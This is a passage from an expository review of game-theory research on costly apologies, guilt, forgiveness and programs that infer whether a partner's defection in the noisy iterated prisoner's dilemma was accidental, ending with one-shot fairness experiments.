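The same reasoning applies to apologies. Suppose that an apology costs the offender k points, whether as compensation, lost face or extra work. Let G be what an honest offender, who will go back to cooperating, gains from forgiveness, and let F be what a false one gains, who plans to defect again. The honest offender will apologise if k is less than G. The false one will not bother if k is more than F. An apology therefore separates them when

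F < k < G

If sincere and insincere offenders value forgiveness equally, a costly apology can separate them only if it costs the insincere offender more.

This illustration uses Axelrod's payoffs and is separate from the published models discussed below. A player has just defected. If his victim does not pardon him, both players will defect from now on and get 1 point a round. If she pardons him, she goes back to cooperating but will never pardon him again. After each round, there is a 0.9 probability of another.

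An honest offender who returns to cooperation gets 3 points instead of 1 in each later round. He can expect 9 more rounds (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), so the pardon is worth 2 × 9 = 18 points to him. An exploiter gets 5 points instead of 1 in the next round, if there is one, and nothing extra after that, so the pardon is worth 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 points to him. If apologising means giving up an amount between 3.6 and 18 points, such as 10, only the honest offender gains by doing it, and the victim can safely forgive anyone who apologises.

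Even a selfish player with the same prospects would do better to cooperate after a pardon, since he could expect 18 points from cooperating and only 3.6 from defecting again. The exploiter must therefore be short-sighted or know something his partner doesn't, most likely that he will soon be leaving. A player who knows that the next round is his last gains a full 4 points from a pardon, so a price must exceed 4 points to deter him too.

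Costly apologies work less well in short relationships. If the probability of another round is w, the pardon is worth 2w/(1 − w) to the honest offender and 4w to the exploiter, and the price of an apology must fall between these two values. At w = 0.6 that is a narrow range, from 2.4 to 3. At w = 0.5 both values are 2, so no price works.

The example also depends on the rule against second pardons. Suppose instead that a player who has paid once can defect several times before his victim gives up on him:

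| Defections that one payment covers | Exploiter's gain | Prices that separate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 to 18 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 to 18 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 9.8 to 18 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 16.9 to 18 |
| 7 | 18.8 | none |
| No limit | 36 | none |

If the victim keeps forgiving because of one apology, that apology soon stops being evidence of anything. If she demands the full price again after every defection, an exploiter gains at most 3.6 points each time he pays, so a price above 3.6 points still deters him.

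A rule against second pardons hurts honest players, however, because they will have more accidents. If one in ten of an honest offender's moves goes wrong, and the victim punishes him forever after his next accident, the first pardon is worth only about 10.4 points to him instead of 18. A victim can avoid this problem by requiring the offender to give up points for every pardon. A victim who requires this for the first pardon but grants later ones freely is the easiest to exploit.

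Making players give up points to apologise also deters deliberate defection by those who value the relationship, as a fine would. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player in good standing who defects on purpose gains 2 points (T − R) and must then apologise to restore cooperation, so he loses overall if each apology takes more than 2 points from him. Even an apology that takes 3 points doesn't prove good intentions, because an exploiter whom nobody trusts would still give up that many to be forgiven and defect again.

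### Caring and competence

In *Apologies as Signals*, Benjamin Ho (2012) develops a theory of when an apology can be believed. His setting resembles a trust game, in which one player gives another money, the money grows, and the recipient decides how much to return. The result the first player sees depends on both her partner's choice and luck, so a disappointing return doesn't prove that he cheated her. She is also unsure of two things about him, which can be thought of as how much he cares about the relationship and how competent he is.

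A verbal apology can be believable when the listener is unsure of both the speaker's intentions and his competence, because admitting fault harms his reputation for competence. A contractor who says a leak was his fault gives his client reason to think that he cares about her but is bad at plumbing. That loss is worth it only if he expects enough future work from her, which a contractor who plans to disappear after the last invoice does not. Blaming the weather protects his reputation, so it gives her less evidence about his intentions.

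Ho's theory predicts more apologies in long relationships, early in relationships, and between well-matched partners. The first prediction follows from the arithmetic in the example above, since forgiveness is worth more when the relationship has longer to run. Early in a relationship, the partners have little record to judge by, so an apology can change an opinion that would be settled after twenty years.

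The mechanism works only when competence matters. A friend who apologises for spilling coffee loses nothing by admitting clumsiness, so his apology is nearly cheap talk. The theory also assumes that players calculate what others will infer from their words, which evolutionary models of apology do not require.

### Apology and forgiveness in evolving populations

In evolutionary game theory, each player follows a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more points spread. In *The Evolution of Guilt*, O'Connor (2016) uses such models to ask how guilt could have benefited the individuals who felt it, even though it is painful and leads people to accept punishment. She reasons that if a behaviour does well in an environment, and guilt causes that behaviour in humans, then that environment should also favour guilt.

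Guilt can benefit people before they do any harm, because anticipating it keeps them from acts that others would punish, or from abandoning a risky joint project that succeeds if everyone stays with it. After a defection, guilt can benefit them by making them apologise. In O'Connor's models, which include reciprocating strategies such as tit-for-tat, apology can do well if it is costly, if it is hard to fake, or if it is somewhat costly and somewhat hard to fake.

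Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018), in *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, examined the trade-off between cost and fakeability. Their prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in place of Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each population contains some mixture of these strategies:

| Strategy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | Always cooperates |
| Defector | Always defects |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the partner defects, then defects forever |
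| Guilt-prone | Plays grim trigger, but apologises after defecting by accident and forgives a partner who apologises |
| Faker | Always defects and apologises each time |

A guilt-prone player's apology always convinces another guilt-prone player. A faker's apology succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the victim defects for the rest of the relationship. Each apology lowers the apologizer's payoff by c, though in some versions fakers lose more.

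If each apology lowers a player's payoff by the same amount, a faker loses far more over a relationship than a guilt-prone player does. With an error rate of 0.01 and a 0.95 probability of another round, a relationship lasts 20 rounds on average, and a guilt-prone player has to apologise in about one relationship in five. A faker who is always believed apologises in every round.

Leaving accidents aside, it is easy to calculate how high the price must be to stop a few fakers from spreading among guilt-prone players. A faker gains 1 point a round by defecting against someone who cooperates. He also pays c and runs a risk of 1 − p that his victim will see through him, which would lose him 1 point in each of the 19 further rounds he can expect. Faking therefore does worse than honest play if

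c > 1 − 19(1 − p)

If fake apologies always succeed, each apology must cost more than 1 point, the gain from a single defection. If one fake in twenty fails, a cost above 0.05 points is enough, and if more than about one in nineteen fails, apologies can be free. Rosenstock and O'Connor, whose model includes accidents, likewise find that the necessary cost falls as apologies get harder to fake and relationships get longer.

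A strategy may resist invaders and still be unlikely to arise. In this model, a population of defectors also resists small groups of every other kind, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting mixture. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers in random proportions. Every population ended up either all guilt-prone or all defecting. When fake apologies succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the guilt-prone strategy won most often at an apology cost of 0.4, of the costs tried. At 90 per cent, the best cost was 0.2. Below 90 per cent, any cost only hurt the guilt-prone players. Raising the cost for fakers alone always helped the guilt-prone players.

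The best apology costs are far too low to separate honest players from fakers. A faker who has just defected can gain almost 2 points from a pardon, so it is worth giving up 0.4 points to apologise, and both kinds of player do so. Guilt-prone players win because fakers lose points on so many apologies and their victims eventually recognise that they are insincere. Accepting apologies can therefore be a good general policy even though an apology doesn't prove that the person making it is sincere.

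Adding grim-trigger players helps the guilt-prone strategy when apologizing lowers a player's payoff only slightly, because grim-trigger players do more damage to defectors and fakers. When apologizing lowers the payoff a lot, grim-trigger players do so well themselves that they reduce the guilt-prone strategy's share of the population.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, studied a repeated game in which a player can pay c points each round to give the partner b points. An intended move goes wrong with some fixed probability. Before play, one player can propose, at a small cost, that both cooperate in every round, and the other accepts or refuses. A player who breaks the agreement owes the other compensation. A strategy specifies whether a player proposes, accepts and honours agreements, and how she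 plays without one.

Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and defected for the rest of the game once an agreement was broken, whether by accident or deliberately. They did better than players who broke off contact. This revenge raised cooperation overall, but it also let accidents destroy agreements between honest players.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who had defected save the agreement by giving the other γ points as an apology. If γ was at least the cost of cooperating, c, the best strategy was to propose agreements, cooperate, apologise for accidents and forgive partners who apologised. This strategy did best when γ was between c and the compensation for breaking the agreement, which was 4c in the main runs. If γ was much higher (about 7c in one scenario with an error rate of 0.1), refusing to apologise and taking revenge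 again did better. If γ was below c, players who made agreements and then repeatedly defected and apologised took over, and there was less cooperation than when nobody could apologise.

The lower limit on γ is c. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gets b − c, and one who defects and apologises gets b − γ, so deliberately defecting and then apologising gives a higher payoff exactly when γ is less than c. A single defection also gains c in this game, so the limit is the same as in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model when every fake apology succeeds. Against exploiters who accept agreements but never propose them, γ has to be slightly higher, because the honest proposer also bears the cost of making the agreement.

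When players could choose both how much to offer and how much to demand, those who demanded more than they would offer always did badly. Apology and forgiveness mattered most when accidents were frequent, and less when cooperation brought little more than players gave up for it.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology sincere if it comes with enough compensation, whatever the apologizing player feels. Their players forgive anyone who gives that compensation, without judging intentions. The model also assumes that both players see every move correctly. When b is 2c, an apology of 3c leaves the victim of an accident better off in that round than cooperation would have, so a player who could falsely claim to be a victim would have a reason to do so.

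In both models, players who are willing to apologise for accidents are also willing to forgive. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare this to a secret handshake that lets players of one type recognise each other, and they leave open how the two habits came to be linked. Neither model includes a player who defects on purpose, regrets it and cooperates from then on. Honest apologies come only from players who defected by accident, so the results are little help in deciding whether to forgive someone who admits to defecting on purpose.

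### Is guilt hard to fake?

If an apology that is harder to fake can be believed with less sacrifice, then a visible emotion that people can't produce at will would be very useful. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that moral emotions such as guilt evolved as honest signals that a person intends to cooperate. Someone who shows real guilt after a defection gives the victim evidence that a calculating exploiter can't easily copy. Guilt benefits the person who feels it, because others take them back without demanding much compensation.

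One objection is that guilt is hard to see. Rosenstock and O'Connor report that Deem and Ramsey (2016), in *Guilt by association?*, point out that guilt, unlike some other emotions, has no characteristic facial expression or posture. An observer has to judge it from words, tone and behaviour, all of which a practised liar can imitate. Rosenstock and O'Connor accept this, so fakes often succeed in their model.

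Their results suggest that Frank's argument can hold in a weaker form. In a relationship of about 20 rounds, fakers gain nothing even from free apologies if more than one in nineteen of those apologies fails. Observers therefore need only a slight ability to detect false guilt, as long as they never trust the faker again. But this calculation assumes that every faker is equally likely to succeed. If a few people can fake guilt perfectly, only the cost of the apology protects observers from them, even when the average detection rate is 90 per cent.

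The probability p is also unlikely to stay fixed. Selection favours players who fake guilt more convincingly where this earns forgiveness, and players who are better at detecting it where it does harm. Rosenstock and O'Connor mention the pressure for better detection but keep p constant, so their model can't show whether fakers or observers would gain the advantage. They also assume that genuine guilt always convinces. If victims sometimes disbelieve an honest apology and then defect forever, more suspicious observers will expose more fakers but also end more good relationships over accidents.

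Deem and Ramsey argue that accounts of guilt as a benefit to cooperation pay little attention to a large body of evidence that guilt harms the people who feel it. A model that deducts 0.2 points from a guilty player for an apology may leave out most of this harm. If the harm is much greater, honest players would find it harder to prosper, though their suffering could make their apologies more convincing if others could see it.

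A player can also apologise, pay compensation and cooperate afterwards without feeling any guilt. Rosenstock and O'Connor concede that other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and that players can escape feuds without apologies, for instance through generous tit-for-tat. They reply that humans did evolve guilt, so the task is to find conditions in which it could have been advantageous, not to rule out every alternative. That is reasonable, but it supports a claim about apologies more strongly than one about feelings. The victim of a defection mainly needs to know whether the person apologising will cooperate from now on, and an apology that requires a large enough sacrifice can be good evidence of that even if the remorse is an act.

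## Simulations: programs that infer whether a defection was an accident

Some programs use the partner's record to judge whether a defection was an accident, and researchers have tested them in simulations. Most of the strategies in the previous sections respond to a defection without trying to find out what caused it. A generous player forgives at random, and a contrite one punishes every unjustified defection once.

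### How the Derived Belief Strategy works

Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, describe the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), a program they based on the trench story. DBS uses a method they call symbolic noise detection. It builds a simple model of its partner's behaviour, treats a move that doesn't fit as a possible accident, and waits to see whether the odd behaviour continues.

The model has four rules, one for each possible outcome of the last round, and each rule gives the probability that the partner will now cooperate. DBS starts by assuming that the partner plays tit-for-tat, so it predicts cooperation if it cooperated in the last round and defection if it defected.

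If the partner has made the same move the last few times a given outcome came up, DBS learns a firm rule that they will always make that move after that outcome. In Au and Nau's illustration, three times is enough. If the partner is less regular, DBS estimates the probability from a weighted average of past moves, in which each round counts 0.75 times as much as the next. A move from ten rounds ago has only about 6 per cent of the weight of the latest one, so DBS adapts quickly to a partner who suddenly changes.

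An average like this works poorly when defections can be accidental. After a long run of mutual cooperation, a single defection lowers the estimated probability of cooperation from 1 to 0.75. Accidents can also happen in a row. Au and Nau calculate that at an error rate of 0.1, a partner has an 84 per cent chance of making two consecutive errors at some point in a game of 200 rounds, a 16 per cent chance of making three and a 1.8 per cent chance of making four.

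DBS therefore uses its firm rules to detect errors. When a move breaks a firm rule, DBS counts the violation but keeps playing as if the rule held. If the partner's next move in the same situation fits the rule, the count returns to zero. If the count passes a threshold, DBS treats the partner's strategy as changed. The threshold was 4 in the version that did best, so DBS revised its model only after five violations with no confirming move in between. It then keeps the old rules only provisionally while it learns new ones.

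To choose a move, DBS looks 60 rounds ahead, assumes that the partner's rules will stay the same, and picks the move with the highest expected total payoff. It cooperates with a partner who seems to play tit-for-tat and usually defects against one who doesn't.

Suppose DBS has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat player for a long time and an error turns one of the partner's moves into a defection. DBS gets 0 points instead of 3, records one violation and cooperates again. The partner has seen only cooperation, so it also cooperates and no feud starts. If the error flips DBS's own move instead, DBS has no record of it, so the partner's retaliation looks unprovoked. DBS tolerates this too, and cooperation resumes. A contrite player would also accept the punishment, but DBS does so without any sign that it had done something wrong.

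This patience makes DBS slow to respond to a partner who really has turned hostile. Au and Nau thought the delay was worthwhile because, in their experience, cooperation was hard to restore after a spell of mutual defection. They write that once DBS does retaliate, it continues until the partner shows "a high degree of remorse", by which they mean cooperating while DBS defects.

### The 2005 tournament

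Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 competition that marked twenty years since Axelrod's work. In the part with execution errors, at a rate of 0.1, each of 165 programs played 200 rounds against every other program and against itself. The organisers ran this five times. These were some of the average scores per game:

| Place | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BWIN | 433.8 |
| 2 | IMM01 | 414.1 |
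| 3 | DBSz, the best version of DBS | 408.0 |
| 25 | T4T, an entry by David Fogel | 390.0 |
| 30 | Tit-for-two-tats, supplied by the organisers | 388.4 |
| 33 | Tit-for-tat, supplied by the organisers | 388.2 |

Seven versions of DBS finished in the top ten, and all nine finished in the top 25.

BWIN and IMM01 won because other programs helped them, not because they judged their partners well. Each entrant could submit up to 20 programs, and three entrants submitted teams of one leader and 19 helpers. The helpers recognised their leader by a coded series of opening moves, then cooperated while it defected, and defected against everybody else. Au and Nau calculated an average score of 379.9 for BWIN's whole team and 351.7 for IMM01's.

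In *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, Au (2006) recalculated the results with some of the helpers left out, choosing them at random and repeating this 100 times for each number removed. On average, DBSz overtook IMM01 once he removed three helpers from each team, and BWIN once he removed nine. Au had submitted 20 programs himself, so he also removed most of his own. This lowered most of the other programs' scores, which suggests that his entries had cooperated widely and had not just fed points to DBSz.

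Against the 105 programs outside the three teams, DBSz cooperated far more successfully than tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, reached mutual cooperation just as often, but its partners exploited it more. The last column of this table follows from the others:

| | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the program defected | Both defected | Points per round |
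|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 2.26 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 2.34 |
| DBSz | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 2.46 |

Another of Au's entries, which learned the partner's behaviour from the weighted average alone, finished around 30th in three runs and around 70th in the other two. This gives only a rough idea of what noise detection added, because the entry also had its own rule for escaping mutual defection.

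Au compared DBS with four simple programs that the organisers had supplied. DBS scored highest against tit-for-tat and against a program that always defected, but it scored much lower than grim against a program that always cooperated. DBS never defects to test its partner, so it cannot discover that such a partner would keep cooperating.

A program's rank also depends on luck and on which other programs enter. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code of its 63 entries. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. Otto Borufsen's entry, which plays much like tit-for-tat but can escape feuds, won 31 per cent.

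Later tests of DBS gave conflicting results. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports 50,000 tournaments with an error rate of 0.05, in which DBS had the highest median score, 2.573 points a round. It beat even programs the researchers had trained for games with errors, though it took six times as long to run as the best of them. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) adds that DBS came 12th among the same 176 strategies when there were no errors. But *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2020), which compares 195 strategies over 45,686 varied tournaments, finds that DBS ranks highly only in those without errors. The difference is probably due to the settings, because DBS needs opponents with regular habits, and these are harder to detect when errors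 are very frequent or opponents are erratic.

### Deliberate defections that look like accidents

Au and Nau admit that a "hypocrite" could exploit DBS by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting on purpose. Under the published rules, a partner could defect every third round without ever raising the violation count above one, because his second cooperation after each defection would confirm the rule and reset the count. As long as DBS tolerated this, he would average 3.67 points a round and DBS would average 2. DBS also keeps a separate count for its provisional rules, which might eventually change its response, but a hypocrite who defected less often would run less risk. Even a better statistical test can take more than the 200 rounds these games lasted to detect a partner who only occasionally adds a deliberate defection.

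Au and Nau considered letting programs tell each other about errors. They doubted that any system of messages could reliably identify accidents unless the players trusted each other completely, for much the same reason that people tend not to believe excuses that are easy to make.

Tournament scores don't show how often a program judges correctly. *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game* (Au, Kraus and Nau, 2007) measured this for a simplified method in two other games. In Chicken, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets 3. Two cooperators get 4 each, and two defectors get nothing. In Battle of the Sexes, the players gain only if they coordinate, but they prefer different ways of doing so. Thirty-seven students wrote a program for each game. The researchers ran the programs with and without a filter that "corrected" any partner's move that broke a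 firm rule. Unlike DBS, the filter corrected the move at once, without waiting for more evidence. Each game had 300 rounds and an error rate of 0.1.

| Average per game | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves flipped by error | 30 | 30 |
| Rounds in which the filter made a prediction | 189 | 173 |
| Share of predictions that were right | 96% | 93% |
| Corrections | 25 | 27 |
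| Share of corrections that were right | 71% | 59% |

Most moves are not errors, and the filter only had to leave those alone, so the 96 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The 71 per cent is more useful to a victim, because it means that when a partner in Chicken acted out of character, it was an accident about seven times in ten. A filter that corrected moves at random would have been right one time in ten.

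The filter raised the average score by only about 10 points out of a possible 1,500 in Chicken and about 2 out of 600 in Battle of the Sexes. Some programs did worse with it, especially strong ones in Battle of the Sexes. Strong programs tended to defect whatever their partner did, so interpreting the partner's moves more accurately helped them little. Au and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy in Battle of the Sexes to partners who changed their pattern of play more often.

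### Intentions as hidden states

DBS checks whether a move fits a rule, while an agent built by Mahadew and Shock estimates the partner's intention directly. The agent models the state of each round as the pair of moves the players intended. It can't see the partner's intended move, so it treats the moves actually played as noisy evidence of the state. After every round, it updates its estimate and learns how the partner's intentions respond to earlier outcomes. It chooses moves partly for the points and partly for what it will learn from them, an approach known as active inference. Mahadew and Shock compare it with a similar agent that treats the moves actually played as the state and therefore can't represent a partner who meant to cooperate but defected by accident.

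To work out how many defections their agent can forgive, they take a stretch of h rounds and compare two explanations. Either the partner meant to cooperate in every round, or he meant to defect in every round. If p is the learned probability that a cooperating partner will mean to cooperate again, the explanations have prior probabilities p^h and 1 − p^h. Suppose that k of the h moves were defections. The odds in favour of the innocent explanation are then

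(p^h / (1 − p^h)) × ((1 − ε)/ε)^(h − 2k)

Each cooperative move multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, and each defection divides them by the same number. The largest number of defections that the agent can still put down to accident is

k* = ⌊ ½ ( h + ln(p^h / (1 − p^h)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε) ) ⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For a single round, this gives the rule from the first section that an accident is the likelier explanation when p is above 1 − ε.

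Take h = 5 and ε = 0.10. Two of these agents playing each other had learned a p of 0.907 after 500 rounds. Then p⁵ is 0.614, so the prior odds are 1.59 to 1. The logarithm of 1.59 is 0.46 and the logarithm of 9 is 2.20, which makes k* = ⌊½(5 + 0.21)⌋ = ⌊2.6⌋ = 2. With two defections in five rounds, the odds are 14 to 1 that the partner meant well throughout. With three, they are almost 6 to 1 that he meant harm. (An appendix table in the paper lists 1 for this case, but the formula and the main table both give 2.)

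Comparing only these extremes makes forgiveness look safer than it is, because a partner who meant to defect in just two of the five rounds fits neither explanation. Mahadew and Shock argue that allowing for such partners lowers k* by at most one, which is hard to reconcile with the one-step formula. If a partner decides independently each round and means to cooperate with probability 0.907, each defection has a 52 per cent chance of being an accident, and two defections have only a 27 per cent chance of both being accidents. This affects the analysis more than the agent, which updates its estimate every round and does not calculate k*.

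### When two inferring agents meet

Mahadew and Shock report that, against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better than the other at most error rates, but the advantage was small. In the shorter runs used to choose settings, both agents averaged 2.57 points a round at ε = 0.10, although the one that inferred intentions reached mutual cooperation more often (63 per cent of rounds, compared with 57 per cent). A player who always cooperated against tit-for-tat would average 2.64. Neither agent knew its partner's strategy at the start, and each lost points while learning it. Against win-stay, lose-shift, both agents learned to exploit the partner, but the one that inferred intentions did so more slowly because it tended to forgive.

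The more striking result came when two of the agents that inferred intentions played each other. They cooperated well when errors were rare, but between ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.15 their cooperation collapsed:

| Error rate | Learned p | p⁵ | k* | Innocent partner forgiven | Hostile partner forgiven | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.954 | 0.79 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 0.907 | 0.61 | 2 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 60% |
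| 0.15 | 0.761 | 0.26 | 2 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 25% |

The agents could still tell accidents from hostility at an error rate of 0.15, but by then there was a lot of real hostility. An unlucky run of errors convinces one agent that its partner is hostile, so it defects deliberately. The partner correctly reads the defection as deliberate and retaliates. Both agents then learn from these rounds that cooperation often breaks down, which lowers p and makes the next error more likely to start another feud. Tit-for-tat has no estimate of its partner that errors could distort, so a match against it doesn't collapse in this way. The simpler agent had cooperated less well when errors were rare, but it declined gradually.

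The collapse depended heavily on the agents' initial expectations. At ε = 0.15, agents that began with no particular expectations cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds, while those that began by expecting the partner to reciprocate cooperated in 71 per cent. Agents also cooperated much more if they were slow to revise their model of the partner's behaviour. In the runs used to choose settings, at ε = 0.10, they cooperated in 74 per cent of rounds if they revised it every 50 rounds, but in only 17 per cent if they revised it every 5. Au and Nau's violation threshold rests on the same idea, that a player should hold on to a good opinion of the partner for a while.

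Mahadew and Shock say their comparison is not quite fair, because only the agent that inferred intentions was told the true error rate. They argue that the other agent couldn't have used the rate, since it doesn't model hidden intentions. But a version of that agent whose starting assumptions allowed for errors recovered much of the advantage. The advantage largely disappeared in the Stag Hunt, because nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator in that game, so there was little reason to worry about the partner's motives.

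### Agents that infer what kind of partner they have

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, had more success with inference when players make errors. Theory of mind is the ability to explain others' actions by their beliefs and desires. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, estimates what its partner cares about by considering three main types: selfish players, altruists who value everybody's payoff equally, and Reciprocators like itself. It values the partner's payoff in proportion to B, the probability it assigns to the partner being a Reciprocator too.

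In one of their examples, a player can pay 1 point to give the other player 3. A Reciprocator called Bob will do this for Alice if 3B is more than 1, so if B is above one third. He starts with B at 0.5 and puts 0.25 on each of the other types. If errors flip one move in ten, his estimates after Alice has had one or two chances to help him are:

| What Alice did | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish | Does Bob help her? |
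|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Refused | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | No |
| Helped | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Helped, then refused | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

Bob turns against Alice if she refuses at the first opportunity, but he overlooks the same refusal if she has been kind once before. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the weight people give to first impressions. Generous tit-for-tat forgives both refusals with the same probability.

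The Reciprocator also has to recognise a justified reprisal. If Alice refuses just after Bob has refused her, she may be a Reciprocator who now thinks he is selfish. Bob assumes that they have both seen the same events, so he can work out what she must think of him and allow for it. This inference serves the same purpose as the record of standing in contrite tit-for-tat.

The researchers ran simulations in which successful types spread through a small population. In varied nine-round sharing games, Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as the error rate was below 0.3. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they did best under almost every mixture of conditions the researchers tried. The simple cooperative strategies broke down at error rates above 0.1, while Reciprocators still won at rates of 0.2 to 0.3.

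Perception errors harmed cooperation much more than execution errors did. In a version where players met only once but everyone watched everyone else, cooperation survived even when the rate of execution errors exceeded 0.20, but selfish players took over once the rate of perception errors reached 0.075. When two players have seen different things, each assumes that the other saw the same thing, and their estimates of each other diverge. Contrite players have the same problem when they disagree about the past.

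Two Reciprocators can therefore cooperate at error rates where Mahadew and Shock's agents fail to. One study measures which type spreads and the other counts cooperative rounds, but the agents' designs suggest a reason for the difference. A Reciprocator starts with a fairly high opinion of its partner and treats the partner's type as fixed, so a reprisal needn't change that opinion. Mahadew and Shock's agents learn the partner's responses from scratch, including any reprisals.

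A player with a good estimate of its partner's strategy must still decide how to act on it. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, studied a player who infers the partner's strategy from many rounds. They found that a player who was somewhat less generous than the inferred strategy could beat a wider range of opponents, while a more generous player did better when cooperation brought large benefits relative to its cost.

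### From programs to people

These simulations show that a player can keep cooperation going by judging intentions from past moves, but that doing so can also make a feud worse if both players revise their opinions too readily. They don't show that people judge this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues base the Reciprocator on psychological research and offer it as a model of human cooperation, but all the players in their study were programs.

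The programs also have information that people usually lack. Like Mahadew and Shock's agent, the Reciprocator has access to the error rate, and its list of possible types includes every type it will meet. Someone whose supplier has delivered late doesn't know how often honest suppliers are late or all the motives this one might have. DBS doesn't use the error rate directly, but Au and Nau entered versions with several different thresholds and learned from the results which was best, whereas a person in a real relationship rarely gets nine attempts.

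DBS also relies on its partners having firm habits. Au and Nau think such habits are common among programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma because clear behaviour makes cooperation easier. Human partners get tired, lose interest or change their minds, so they may have no firm rule for a defection to break.

People can also do harm by mistake in more ways than these programs allow for. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) modeled how an observer might interpret other people's mistakes, partly because such judgements matter for blame and forgiveness. In their model, a person can confuse one goal with another, plan badly by not thinking far enough ahead, or do something other than what they intended. An execution error in the prisoner's dilemma is only the last of these. A supplier who delivers late because he planned his week badly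 did what he meant to do, but didn't mean to let his customer down. His customer might reasonably blame him more than a player whose move a computer flipped, and less than one who defected for the money.

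## One-shot games that separate intention from outcome

The programs described so far had to infer a partner's intentions from a long record of moves. To study how people respond to an intention they already know, economists and psychologists usually use one-shot games, in which two strangers interact once and anonymously. The first player makes a choice that affects the second player's earnings, and the second can then give up money to raise or lower the first player's earnings.

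A player who cares only about money will not give any up to punish someone in a one-shot game, because there is no next round in which the punishment could pay off. Anyone who gives up money to hurt a player who treated him badly must care about how little he got, what the other player meant to do, or both. The experimenter can vary the outcome and the intention separately. In some of these games the response is free, so a selfish player has no reason to prefer one response to another, and the results show only what people do when it costs them nothing.

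### Judging an act by its alternatives

Economists have explained such behaviour in two main ways. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of inequality aversion, people dislike having more or less than others, however the difference came about. In the models of intention-based fairness by Matthew Rabin (1993) and by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004), people respond to kindness with kindness and to unkindness with unkindness, and how kind an act is depends on what else the player could have done.

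Suppose Ann divides 10 points and gives Ben 2. If her only alternative was to give him 5, the midpoint of what he could have got is 3.5, so her choice was unkind by 1.5 points. If her only alternative was to give him nothing, the midpoint is 1, so her choice was kind by 1 point. A player who is averse to inequality would react to the 8–2 split the same way in both cases. Experiments favour the intention models on this point. *Beyond Outcomes* (Schächtele, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2011) reports that people reject a poor offer more often if the alternative was an equal split than if it was a worse offer. *Testing theories of fairness* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2008) suggests that this is why politicians and business leaders like to say that there is no alternative.

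The same reasoning covers execution errors. With Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 0.1, a partner who means to cooperate gives a cooperator 2.7 points on average, and one who means to defect gives 0.3. The midpoint is 1.5, so meaning to cooperate is kind by 1.2 points, even when an error turns the move into a defection and the cooperator gets nothing. If people responded only to kindness in this sense, they would never punish a defection they knew was accidental.

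### Offers drawn at random

The simplest way to remove intention is to let chance make the choice. *When social outcomes aren't fair* (Blount, 1995) did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Responders accepted substantially lower offers from a random device than from a person who stood to gain. Falk and colleagues admired how carefully Blount matched the odds of the random offers to those of human ones, but they had two objections. First, people facing human offers had also made offers themselves before learning their roles, while those facing random offers had not. Second, in one version the experimenters made the proposals but led participants to believe that other people had, and some participants may have noticed the deception.

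Falk and colleagues used a richer game in which two players start with 12 points each. Player A can take up to 6 points from player B, or give B up to 6, which the experimenter triples. B can then reward A by passing points back, or sanction A by giving up her own points, removing 3 of A's for each one she gives up. If A takes the full 6, he has 18 and B has 6, and B can make them equal only by giving up all 6, which leaves both with nothing.

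In one treatment A chose his move, and in the other the experimenter chose it by rolling two ten-sided dice in front of B. The odds were copied from people's choices in an earlier experiment. B knew them in both treatments, so she had no reason to expect harsher moves from the dice than from a person. When the dice decided, 30 per cent of the B players neither rewarded nor punished any move, whereas every B player did one or the other when A decided. B players still responded to the dice, though less strongly, which suggests that people also care about the outcome itself.

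A dice roll differs from an ordinary accident, though, because the player has no control over the result, whereas a supplier who delivers late has usually made some choices that affected the delivery. If people respond less strongly to a harmful move when dice chose it, they may be excusing anyone who meant no harm, or only those who could not have prevented it.

### A high wage and bad luck

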